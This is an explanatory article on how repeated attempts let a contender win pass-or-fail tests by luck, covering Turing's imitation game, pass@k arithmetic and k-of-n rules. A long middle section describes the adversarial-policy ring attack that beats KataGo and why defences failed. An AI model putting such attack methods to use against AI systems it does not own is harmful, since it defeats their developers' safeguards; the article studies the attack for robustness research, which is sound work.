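# Lucky passes in repeated tests: contests that one side needs to win only once

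## What a pass-or-fail contest measures and how luck enters it

A pass-or-fail contest judges ability using a test with two possible results. Examples include a driving test and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince human judges that it is a person. Every such test sometimes gives the wrong result. Even if a lucky pass is rare on a single attempt, the chance of getting at least one grows with each attempt, so a contender who can retake the test many times and needs to pass only once can succeed without the ability being tested.

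Suppose a machine cannot really hold a conversation, but has a 5% chance of fooling a jury because the jurors are tired or happen to ask the few questions it handles well. Its makers may bring it before twenty juries, and they win if a single jury takes it for a human. Over twenty juries, such a machine fools one on average. The other side wins only if all twenty juries reach the correct verdict. The contest therefore favours the machine, even though each jury is very likely to recognise it as one.

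An *attempt* is one run of the test that ends in a pass or a fail. In this case, it is one session before one jury. The *contender* is the side trying to pass, usually the machine and its makers. The *opponents* win if the contender never passes. They are the judges in a Turing test, the human players in a poker match, and the defenders in an attack on a computer network.

### Lucky passes and missed passes

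A test can be wrong in two ways. A *lucky pass*, or false positive, is a pass by a contender that lacks the ability the test is meant to detect. A *missed pass*, or false negative, is a fail by a contender that has the ability. The *luck rate*, p, is the chance that a contender without the ability passes a single attempt. In the example, p is 0.05.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, imagines a machine that could pass only by luck because it answers every question with random keystrokes. There is an astronomically small chance that the keystrokes form sensible replies and the judge takes the machine for a person. Nobody would consider the machine intelligent because of such a pass. Shieber adds that more tests or longer ones change the odds of a false positive but never bring them to zero.

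Luck rates in real contests are much higher than that, because real contenders have some skill and real judges make mistakes. So p depends on both the contender and the test. The same machine probably has a higher luck rate with bored judges who have two minutes than with alert judges who may ask anything for an hour.

"Lacks the ability" also needs defining, since hardly anyone always succeeds or always fails. For Shieber, a contender has a general capacity if it would succeed in more than some chosen share, say half, of all the cases that could come up. An able contender can therefore sometimes fail and an unable one can sometimes succeed. Luck here means passing without the ability, so an able contender's pass can be improbable without being lucky. For example, a strong chess program might face a test so severe that it passes only one time in ten, but if it does pass, the verdict is correct.

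A machine can also pass without the ability by cheating, for example if a person in the next room secretly types its replies. This doesn't depend on chance, so the machine would pass before later juries too. Extra attempts, counted honestly, tend to expose a contender that was lucky, but they don't help detect cheating.

Rules about the number of attempts also don't help when a test measures the wrong thing. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible input. It would pass a Turing test reliably, without luck or a hidden helper, but many people would still deny that it thinks. The dispute is about whether conversation is good evidence of thought, and such rules can't settle it.

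### Turing's imitation game

The main example is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" The game starts with three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in this game as in the one between a man and a woman.

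So the original standard compares two error rates. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, points out that the man-and-woman game is part of the test's scoring, though readers often take it for a warm-up. By this standard, a single fooled interrogator would not show that the machine had passed, because interrogators also make mistakes when both players are human.

Both kinds of error occurred at the first Loebner Prize competition, a public contest based on Turing's test, in 1991. According to *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis, ten judges conversed with eight terminals, six run by programs and two by people. Three judges took one of the people, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and several judges thought she knew too much about it to be human. If each verdict counts as an attempt, those are three clear missed passes, since a human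 must have whatever human-like ability the test is meant to detect. Two judges thought one of the programs was more likely to be human than Clay, though it was producing stock lines more or less at random.

In the three-player form, missed passes are unavoidable because the interrogator has to name one of the two players as the machine. Even if both were people, one of them would "fail". *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes Shieber to the effect that failing one run indicates nothing, and concludes that the test is statistical and needs many verdicts from many judges. A perfect imitator leaves the interrogator guessing, so it passes only about half of its single runs. A hopeless program also passes half of its runs if the interrogator makes no effort and tosses a coin, so a single run cannot distinguish it from the perfect imitator.

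Turing accepted that his game might fail some machines that can think. He granted that it might be weighted too heavily against the machine, which could do something worth calling thinking but do it very differently from a person. Copeland reads him as holding that success in the game is arguably enough to show thinking, but that a thinking machine could still fail.

### A forecast, and a remark on the radio

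The most quoted number in Turing's paper is 70%. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least three times in ten.

This was a forecast of how far machines would have come by about 2000. Turing presented it as his own belief and defended conjectures as useful for research, provided that nobody confuses them with proved facts. He did not say that a machine passes when it reaches that figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the percentage and the length of the conversation as adjustable in the test and fixed only in the prediction. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*,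 calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass by the turn of the century. In 1952 he said that this was at least 100 years off if the judges could ask anything they liked, which is hard to reconcile with a pass mark he expected machines to reach by 2000.

Turing's forecast has nevertheless been treated as a pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that Turing set no strict threshold, but that later interpreters often cite one of roughly 67 to 70% correct identifications. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) attributes to Turing's "original proposal" a rule that convincing 30% of people is enough. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) trace a much-publicised claim of a pass in 2014 to the same misreading. They also ran the man-and-woman game that Turing named as the comparison. Interrogators were right only 43% of the time,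 which would be a much harder standard for a machine to meet than 70%. The forecast was wrong about the date, but machines have since reached the level Turing predicted. In a Finnish test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right about a language model in 17 of 36 final verdicts.

The misreading does practical harm because it leads people to apply the 30% figure to one small jury. A machine that fools only one judge in ten, far short of Turing's forecast, will fool three or more of ten judges who decide separately about 7% of the time. If three judges out of ten counts as a pass, that is the test's luck rate for this machine, slightly worse than the 5% in the opening example. Turing's forecast was about the average interrogator's chances, which one jury of ten can estimate only roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turing never said how many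 trials he wanted, but that decent evidence about a 70% chance would take a reasonably large number.

Turing came closest to saying so in a discussion on the BBC's Third Programme, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He described a simpler version of the test, in which a jury questions one hidden party at a time. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine passes only if it fools "a considerable proportion" of them. He added that each jury should have to judge "quite a number of times", and that the hidden party should sometimes really be a man.

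Shieber takes this as a sign that Turing thought of the test as statistical, and that seems right, though Turing gave a different reason. He wanted to stop jurors from answering "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. Such a jury would have a luck rate of zero, but it would also fail every able machine and every human. Mixing in real people makes its missed passes visible. Turing's proposal therefore guards against missed passes at least as much as lucky ones, and a contest designer who cares only about keeping lucky machines out will overlook its use against missed passes.

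Turing's paper has another example relevant to repeated attempts, in a passage on telepathy (for which he thought the evidence strong). An interrogator holds up playing cards and asks both players to name the suit. The telepathic man gets 130 right out of 400, while the machine, guessing at random, gets perhaps 104, so the interrogator can tell them apart. The statistical point holds whether or not telepathy is real. Guessing among four suits should give about 100 correct answers, and it reaches 130 less than once in a thousand such series. The count over 400 cards is therefore good evidence of whether a player is guessing, while a single correct card is almost none, since a guesser names one card in four correctly.

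### Once is enough, or every time

If the rule had been that a player wins by naming at least one of the 400 cards correctly, the guessing machine would have been practically certain to win. Under this *once-is-enough rule*, the contender wins if it passes at least one attempt. The opening example uses this rule, and people sometimes slip into it without saying so. The New Atlantis asks whether failed contests could ever count against Turing's idea, or whether people will just keep holding new ones until a result bears it out. If one pass is enough and nobody limits the attempts, no number of failures can settle the matter, because the contender might still pass a later attempt.

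The opposite extreme is the *every-time rule*, under which the contender wins only if it passes every attempt. In an example Shieber describes from computer science, a prover claims to be able to tell two complicated networks apart. A verifier secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks which it was. A prover who can tell them apart always answers correctly, but one who can't has to guess and is right half the time. Because the prover must answer correctly in every round, each extra round halves the chance of a lucky win, which falls below one in a thousand after ten rounds.

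Requiring a prover to pass every run works because an honest prover never fails. The same rule would not work in the imitation game. Even a perfect imitator, or an actual human in its place, passes each three-player run only about half the time, so either would be about as unlikely as a guessing prover to pass ten runs in a row.

The two rules differ in which side bears the *burden of error*, meaning which side loses when chance goes against it. Under the once-is-enough rule, the opponents bear it, because one careless verdict loses them the whole contest, while bad luck loses the contender only one attempt out of many. Under the every-time rule, the contender bears it, because one unlucky fail is final and the opponents can be wrong in every attempt but one and still win.

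The side that carries the burden of error is not necessarily likely to lose. Judges who face three attempts by a machine with a luck rate of one in a million carry the whole burden but are very unlikely to lose. If they face twenty attempts at 5% each, they are more likely than not to lose. Turing suggested collecting many verdicts and looking at the proportion, which avoids both extremes because a single stray verdict changes the count by only one and usually doesn't change the result.

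## How likely is a lucky win when one success is enough?

The claim that twenty attempts at 5% each will probably produce a lucky win rests on a short calculation. It is easiest to start with the chance that the contender never passes. If its luck rate is p, it fails a single attempt with a chance of 1 − p. Suppose the attempts are *independent*, which means that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. Then the chances multiply. A machine with a luck rate of 5% fails two juries running with a chance of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and it fails n juries running with a chance of (1 − p)^n. In every other case it has passed at least once, so:

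chance of at least one pass in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the contender's chance of winning by luck under the once-is-enough rule. Under the every-time rule it has to pass all n attempts, and multiplying again gives:

chance of passing all n attempts = p^n

A second attempt raises this machine's chance of a lucky win from 5% to 9.75% under the once-is-enough rule and cuts it to 0.25% under the every-time rule. (People who test AI agents call these pass@k and pass^k.) The table shows the chance for more attempts under the once-is-enough rule, with a luck rate of 1% for comparison.

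| Attempts (n) | Average number of passes, p = 5% | At least one pass, p = 5% | At least one pass, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1 | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92.3% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 63.4% |

About 36% of machines with a 5% luck rate never pass in twenty attempts. Adding up the chances gives np, which is 1 here, but np is the average number of passes, not the chance of passing at least once. Some machines pass two or three times, so others must never pass for the average to be 1.

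When np is small, more than one lucky pass is rare, so np is a good estimate of the chance of at least one. For np up to 0.2, the estimate is at most about 10% higher than the exact chance. With a luck rate of p = 1% and n = 5 attempts, np is 5% and the exact chance is 4.9%.

Another shortcut is that the contender has an even chance of a lucky win after about 0.69/p attempts, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For a luck rate of 5%, this is 13.9 attempts. By the exact formula, the chance is just below one half after 13 attempts and just above it after 14. For a luck rate of one in a million, it is nearly 700,000 attempts, which a password-guessing program could make but no jury could sit through. A machine at the level Turing forecast, which fools three interrogators in ten, has a 51% chance of fooling at least one of the first two it meets.

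### How rarely the opponents may err

A designer usually starts from the other end, with a limit on the chance that luck decides the whole contest. Suppose the limit is 5% and the contender gets twenty attempts. An incapable machine must then fail all twenty with a chance of 95%, so it must fail each one with a chance equal to the twentieth root of 0.95, which is about 99.74%. The judges may wrongly pass it in only about 0.26% of attempts, or once in 390. For any overall limit α, the luck rate each attempt may have is:

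p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

To keep the overall chance of a lucky win at about 5%, the judges can err about 1% of the time with five attempts, and only 0.1% with fifty. If there are twenty attempts, judges who are wrong 5% of the time err about twenty times too often.

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. If a laboratory tests twenty useless drugs and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one drug will probably seem to work. The formula above is the *Šidák correction*, named after Zbyněk Šidák, and it is exact when the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* is simpler and divides the overall limit by the number of tests. For twenty attempts it gives 5% / 20 = 0.25%, which is only slightly stricter than Šidák's figure. It works because the chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. This holds whether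 or not the attempts are independent, so a designer who doesn't know how the attempts are related should use Bonferroni's figure.

Such a low luck rate is hard to verify. Judges with a luck rate of 2% would still have a 13% chance of examining a hundred incapable machines without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the luck rate is no higher than 0.26%, the designer would need about 1,170 correct verdicts in a row, which is more tests than most organisers of Turing tests could run.

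Judges under pressure never to be fooled may also start calling everyone a machine, which Turing wanted to prevent by mixing in real people. Allowing fewer attempts, or requiring more than one pass (a k-of-n rule), may well be easier than finding nearly perfect judges.

Under the every-time rule, the contender is the side that must be nearly perfect. A capable contender that passes 90% of its attempts will pass ten in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.349). To have a 95% chance of passing all ten, it would need to pass 99.5% of single attempts. If one pass in ten were enough, the same contender would lose about once in ten billion contests. The every-time rule therefore suits a designer who wants to measure reliability as well as ability.

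### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, and when they aren't, the numbers in the table can be badly wrong. In a guessing game, for example, one person thinks of a whole number from 1 to 20, and a contender who has no idea what it is gets twenty guesses and needs to be right once. Before the game starts, each guess has a 5% chance of being right.

If the number changes at random after every guess, the guesses are independent and the chance of at least one hit is 64.2%. If the number stays the same and the contender keeps repeating one guess, the chance is 5% however long the game lasts. If the number stays the same and the contender never repeats a guess, a hit is certain. A luck rate of 5% over twenty attempts can therefore give an overall chance anywhere from 5% to 100%.

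Repeated attempts can add less to the chance of a lucky win when the same machine makes all of them. Suppose that all of a company's designs lack the ability, but one in ten has a trick that works on half of all juries, and the rest never pass. A design picked at random has a 5% chance of passing its first attempt (a tenth of a half), the same as in the table. If that design makes twenty attempts, it is almost certain to pass at least once if it has the trick. The overall chance of a lucky win is therefore about 10%, compared with 64% if each attempt had an independent 5% chance.

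The average number of passes in twenty attempts is still one, but one design in ten gets about ten passes and the rest get none. Five attempts already give a 9.7% chance of a lucky win, and the next fifteen add almost nothing.

Opponents can also learn more from failures in this case, if they know how much designs differ. With independent attempts at 5%, a machine that has failed five times still has a 5% chance at its sixth attempt. In the mixture, five failures make it very likely that the design has no trick, and the chance at the sixth attempt falls to about 0.17%. A single pass proves that the design has the trick, so its next attempt has a 50% chance.

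Mixtures like this always lower the chance of at least one pass, and raise the chance of passing every time, compared with independent attempts at the same average luck rate. In the example, a random design passes two attempts running 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.25% if the attempts were independent. Five passes in a row are 10,000 times as likely as they would be with independent attempts. So someone who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the danger of a lucky win under the once-is-enough rule and underestimate it, perhaps enormously, under the every-time rule. The second mistake seems worse to methodical designers, who tend to choose the every-time rule for safety.

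Manufacturers have the same problem. *When Are Two Tests Better Than One?* (2025) examines factories that test a semiconductor device a second time before accepting or scrapping it. If the two results tend to agree for reasons other than the device's quality, assuming they are independent makes the procedure look more accurate than it is. Whether the second test helps depends heavily on what the factory does when the results conflict. In a contest, a pass and a fail together count as a win under the once-is-enough rule and a loss under the every-time rule.

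The protection that a mixture gives the opponents disappears if the company can change designs. If it picks twenty designs at random and tries each once, the attempts are independent again and the chance of a lucky win returns to 64%. If it tries each design twenty times, the chance is 88%. Limiting the attempts per design therefore does little unless the number of designs is also limited.

#### Shared judges

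Using the same judges can also correlate the results of repeated attempts. Suppose that one jury in ten is gullible and passes an incapable machine half the time, while the others never do. If a new jury sits for each of twenty attempts, the machine will probably meet a gullible one, and its chance of a lucky win is 64%. If one jury sits for all twenty, the chance is 10%. The opponents might therefore prefer to keep the same jury, even though using many different judges sounds fairer. But if that jury is gullible, it will pass the machine about ten times, and an onlooker may mistake those verdicts for ten independent pieces of evidence. Keeping the same jury also gives the machine's makers time to study its habits.

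Even judges who sit only once may not reach independent verdicts if they discuss their impressions or read about a previous session in the newspaper. One pass can also make another less likely, because a judge who has just been fooled may be harder to fool next time.

The format of a Turing test can also make some verdicts depend on others. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, treats each questioning as a *Bernoulli trial*, a random event with two outcomes, like a coin toss. In the three-player game, one decision settles the results of both hidden players, so ten sessions yield at most ten independent verdicts, though a careless organiser could report twenty. In the two-player game, the interrogator questions one hidden party at a time, so the verdict on the machine doesn't determine the verdict on the human.

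Giunti counts a machine as fully successful if interrogators take it for human at least as often as they correctly recognise a human. In the three-player game, the machine therefore needs a pass rate of at least 50%. In the two-player form, the required rate depends on how often interrogators recognise real people. If they do so 75% of the time, a machine that passes half its sessions falls short.

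### Learning between attempts

A contender that never repeats a wrong guess does better than chance because it uses what earlier attempts have revealed. More realistic contenders learn less systematically. For example, the makers of a machine can read the transcript of a failed session and fix the answer that exposed it as a machine. Each attempt i then has its own luck rate, pᵢ, and the chance of failing all n attempts is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

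Even slow learning makes a pass much more likely. Suppose the luck rate starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points after each failure, reaching 23% at the tenth attempt. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is then 78%, compared with 40% without learning. Learning also halves the number of attempts the contender needs for a better than even chance of passing, from fourteen to seven.

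The contender may learn the ability itself, in which case its eventual pass is correct. Or it may learn something about the test, such as a topic on which the judges are weak. It then still lacks the ability, but its success is not really luck. After the first pass, a contender that got through by chance still has only a 5% chance of passing each time, while one that has found a weakness can keep using it until the opponents notice and correct it.

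Opponents can learn too. Judges who hear about a trick can watch for it, which lowers p again. The contender gains most when it can practise against an opponent that never changes, as is often the case with computer programs.

### People against KataGo

In the best-documented case, people looked for a way to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, fencing off territory and capturing each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

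Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for a strategy that would beat KataGo. They needed only one strategy to succeed, so each one they tried was in effect a separate attempt.

They searched by training a second program, the *adversary*, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from them. The adversary could learn something even from the games it lost. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but on the board it could only make legal moves. Because it started from random play, it would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength program and learned slowly. So the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

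A Go game ends when both players pass. The first weakness the researchers found was that the adversary could get KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind under the computer rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, though only against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

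A new adversary, trained against the corrected program, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo's network misjudges such rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones. With enough search to be much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games. With so much search that a single move would take over an hour on expensive home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

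Luck can't explain those results. But the adversary isn't good at Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to human amateurs. If the test was meant to detect strength at Go, the adversary passed it repeatedly without being strong.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot, run by someone unconnected with the project, in more than 90% of games. Pelrine won even after letting the bot place nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would win practically every game against anyone. Finding the weakness took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, but once it was found, one person could use it repeatedly.

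#### What an ordinary win looks like

For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, played three official games against KataGo in July 2026. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. He had five hours of thinking time per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers meant these terms to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

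Shin lost the first game and won the other two. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a report in the Korean newspaper 서울신문, credits the decisive win to a strategy of building territory and avoiding fights. If the chances really were equal and the games independent, Shin had an 87.5% chance of winning at least one game, 50% of winning the match and 12.5% of winning all three games, which had been the goal beforehand. The match result is therefore roughly what we would expect from two well-matched sides, and it gives us little basis for predicting a fourth game. Pelrine's results do let us predict the next game, even though Pelrine was giving the program stones and Shin was receiving them.

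PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Shin was at most the first to do so in an official game, because Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier with the ring attack.

#### One weakness, many programs

Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the ring attack to beat several strong programs besides KataGo, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The programs probably share the flaw because they all learned in much the same way, largely by playing against themselves. If an organiser replaced KataGo with one of them after a loss, the opponents' chance of winning the next game would not be independent of the earlier result.

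The adversary program, which had trained only on KataGo, did much worse than human attackers against the other programs. Without any adjustment, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those would be heavy losses in a contest over average results, but they are quite promising when one win is enough. If the games are independent, the adversary has a 72% chance of beating Leela Zero at least once in twenty games, and a 51% chance of beating ELF OpenGo at least once. Amateurs can beat the adversary, whereas ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

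#### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a newly trained network using modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It still used a ring, with slightly different play around it.

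In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later networks. The KataGo team had kept training on ring positions, adding new ones as people found them. After further training, one adversary nevertheless raised its win rate from 0% back up to 92%. Another adversary found a different kind of mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot safely recapture. The team added examples of these newer attacks in February 2024, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with that network using a very high level of search.

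For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo to resist an adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had been trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, still beat it in 81% of games when KataGo used moderate search.

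With eight times as much search, the defended program held that adversary to a 4% win rate. That is a successful defence for someone who cares about average results, but if the games are independent, the attacker has an even chance of winning at least once in 17 games. The final adversary from the arms race won 42% of games at a still higher level of search.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently. They suspected that the old design might be causing the weakness. The new program played at a professional level, but it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. It also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played a program of this type. They think learning through self-play is the more likely cause, since a program that plays only against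 a copy of itself may never come across a strategy that neither would try.

The results leave open the possibility of a successful defence. Training a program against any one known attack took fairly little computing power, and in the arms race the search for new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Later attacks also tended to need more computing power or win less often than the first. But resisting one ring attack did not protect the program against the next, although humans find the variants about equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a much wider range of attacks, or letting the program adapt while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. With the second approach, attackers could no longer practise against a program that never changes.

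Strong players still regard the attack as a way to win. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost all three games of a 2017 match against AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play stupidly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that this is finding a bug, not winning by real strength. His description fits what Pelrine did, but it is a player's statement, not a test. Ke Jie was also sure that the trick would have beaten AlphaGo in 2017, which is plausible because many similar programs share the flaw.

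KataGo has since moved to its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they play significantly better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Those improvements are in ordinary positions. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also played ordinary positions at a professional level but still lost to the ring attack.

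## How many successes should be required?

The once-is-enough rule and the every-time rule each make one side lose after a single unlucky result, and most contests need something in between. Under a *k-of-n rule*, the organisers fix the number of attempts, n, in advance, and the contender wins if it passes at least k of them. Setting k to 1 gives the once-is-enough rule, and setting k to n gives the every-time rule. With any k in between, neither side loses because of a single unlucky result.

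The chance of winning comes from counting the ways to pass. A contender with a pass rate of p passes two attempts and then fails a third with a chance of p × p × (1 − p). The fail could equally come first or second, so the chance of exactly two passes in three attempts is 3p²(1 − p). In general, if the attempts are independent:

chance of exactly j passes in n attempts = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

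Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of n. Adding up these chances for every j from k to n gives the chance of winning.

### Ten attempts at 30% and 70%

Suppose that a contender that lacks the ability passes 30% of its attempts and one that has it passes 70%. The table shows how often a test of ten attempts gives the wrong result for each.

| Passes required out of 10 | Unable contender wins | Able contender loses |
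|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 97.2% |

If one pass is enough, nearly every unable contender wins by luck. If the contender has to pass all ten, nearly every able one loses. Six is a reasonable compromise, with 4.7% lucky wins and 15% missed passes. (The two columns mirror each other only because 30% and 70% are equally far from 50%.)

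With ten attempts, no choice of k brings both error rates below 15%, but more attempts make this possible. If the contender must pass 11 of 20 attempts, an unable contender wins 1.7% of the time and an able one loses 4.8% of the time. Requiring 26 passes out of 50 lowers these error rates to about 0.1% and 0.2%.

Both errors shrink because the gap between the contenders grows faster than the effect of luck. In ten attempts the contenders average three and seven passes, and each one's count typically differs from its average by about 1.4. In fifty attempts the averages are 15 and 35, but the typical deviation is only 3.2. Five times as many attempts make the gap five times as wide but the deviation only about 2.2 times as large (the square root of five).

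### The operating characteristic curve

Real contenders don't come in just two strengths. An *operating characteristic curve* covers all of them by plotting the chance of winning the contest against the true pass rate on a single attempt. These are some points on the curves for four rules:

| True pass rate | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
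| 30% | 97.2% | 4.7% | 0.0006% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 37.7% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 63.3% | 0.6% | 56.1% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 85.0% | 2.8% | 95.2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 34.9% | over 99.9% |

A perfect test would have a step-shaped curve, at 0% for every unable contender and 100% for every able one. When one success is enough, the curve rises steeply even at very low pass rates, so the test can only separate contenders that almost never pass from all the others. When every attempt must succeed, the curve stays near 0% until the pass rate is very high. The curves for 6 of 10 and 30 of 50 are both steepest around a 60% pass rate, but the curve for 30 of 50 is much closer to a step.

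Even on that curve, a contender whose true pass rate is 60% wins little more than half the time. More attempts would not change this much, because there is always some pass rate at which a contender wins about half the time. The designer therefore has to choose a pass rate at which a contender should nearly always win and a lower one at which it should nearly always lose, and accept that results in between will depend on luck.

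Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, advises people who test US military equipment on how many successes to require. In one example, a system that works 90% of the time should pass, one that works 80% of the time should fail, and each kind of error may happen at most 10% of the time. This requires 86 attempts, of which at least 74 must succeed. Cutting both error rates to 5% raises the number of attempts to 139. Keeping them at 10% but failing systems that work 85% of the time raises it to 288. Distinguishing between similar systems therefore takes many more attempts than reducing the error rates for dissimilar ones.

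Truett warns against the common practice of naming only one level. Suppose the requirement is 90% and the testers want strong evidence, from fifty attempts, that a system exceeds it. They can allow only one or two failures. A system that works 95% of the time exceeds the requirement, but it would pass just 28% of the time with one failure allowed and 54% with two.

### Sharing the errors

Once n is fixed, changing k can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. In the example with ten attempts, raising k from five to six lowers the rate of lucky wins by about ten percentage points and raises the able contender's loss rate by the same amount. Raising k from six to seven lowers the rate of lucky wins by only 3.7 points and raises the loss rate by 20 points.

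If able and unable contenders are equally likely to enter, requiring six passes is best when a lucky win does more harm than a missed pass but less than 5.4 times as much. Requiring seven is worthwhile only if a lucky win does more than 5.4 times as much harm, and requiring eight makes sense if it does about 30 times as much. An organiser who awards a large prize should probably require a different number of passes from one who only invites the winner to a further test, even with the same judges and machines.

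The best requirement also depends on the share of entrants who are able. If nine in ten are unable, nine entrants could pass by luck for every able one who could be turned away. Requiring seven passes is then best, even if both errors are equally harmful.

In Truett's field the two sides are the maker of a system and its buyer. Suppose a good system succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 80%. If the buyer requires 44 successes in fifty attempts, a bad system is accepted 10% of the time and a good one is rejected 23% of the time. Requiring 43 changes these rates to 19% and 12%. Truett offers no formula for choosing between the two requirements, and there can't be one until somebody decides how serious each mistake is.

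All these figures assume independent attempts, and a k-of-n rule can fail badly without that. In the earlier company example, one design in ten has a trick that works on half of all juries, so the average pass rate is 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, requiring six passes out of twenty would cut the chance of a lucky win to 0.03%. For a design picked at random from this company, the chance is 9.8%, barely lower than if one pass were enough, because a design with the trick usually gets about ten passes. Requiring sixteen would reduce it to 0.06%. The contest's designer has to choose k based on the most successful kind of unable contender, since there may be no contender with the average pass rate.

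### The Turing test as an interactive proof

Shieber uses similar reasoning to defend the Turing test against the philosopher Ned Block. Block argued in 1981 that no amount of good conversation can prove intelligence. His example was a machine with stored replies, like the one Shannon and McCarthy had imagined. Shieber agrees that a finite number of conversations cannot logically prove what a machine would do in all the others. But computer scientists have a slightly weaker kind of proof, the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier questions a prover until the chance of a mistake is as small as the verifier likes.

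The game with two scrambled networks is an interactive proof, in which the chance of a lucky win after n rounds is 1/2^n. Shieber uses interactive proofs as an analogy for the Turing test, to show how a sample of behaviour can justify a conclusion about a general capacity. He does not claim that a Turing test is an interactive proof in the strict mathematical sense.

A Turing test can't demand success in every round, because people sometimes give odd answers too. Shieber counts a machine as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and passes it if it does so in more than three quarters of those tried. Shieber compares all possible conversations to a black board, with a red area for those in which the machine would reply sensibly. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random land on red, the red area very probably covers more than half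 the board.

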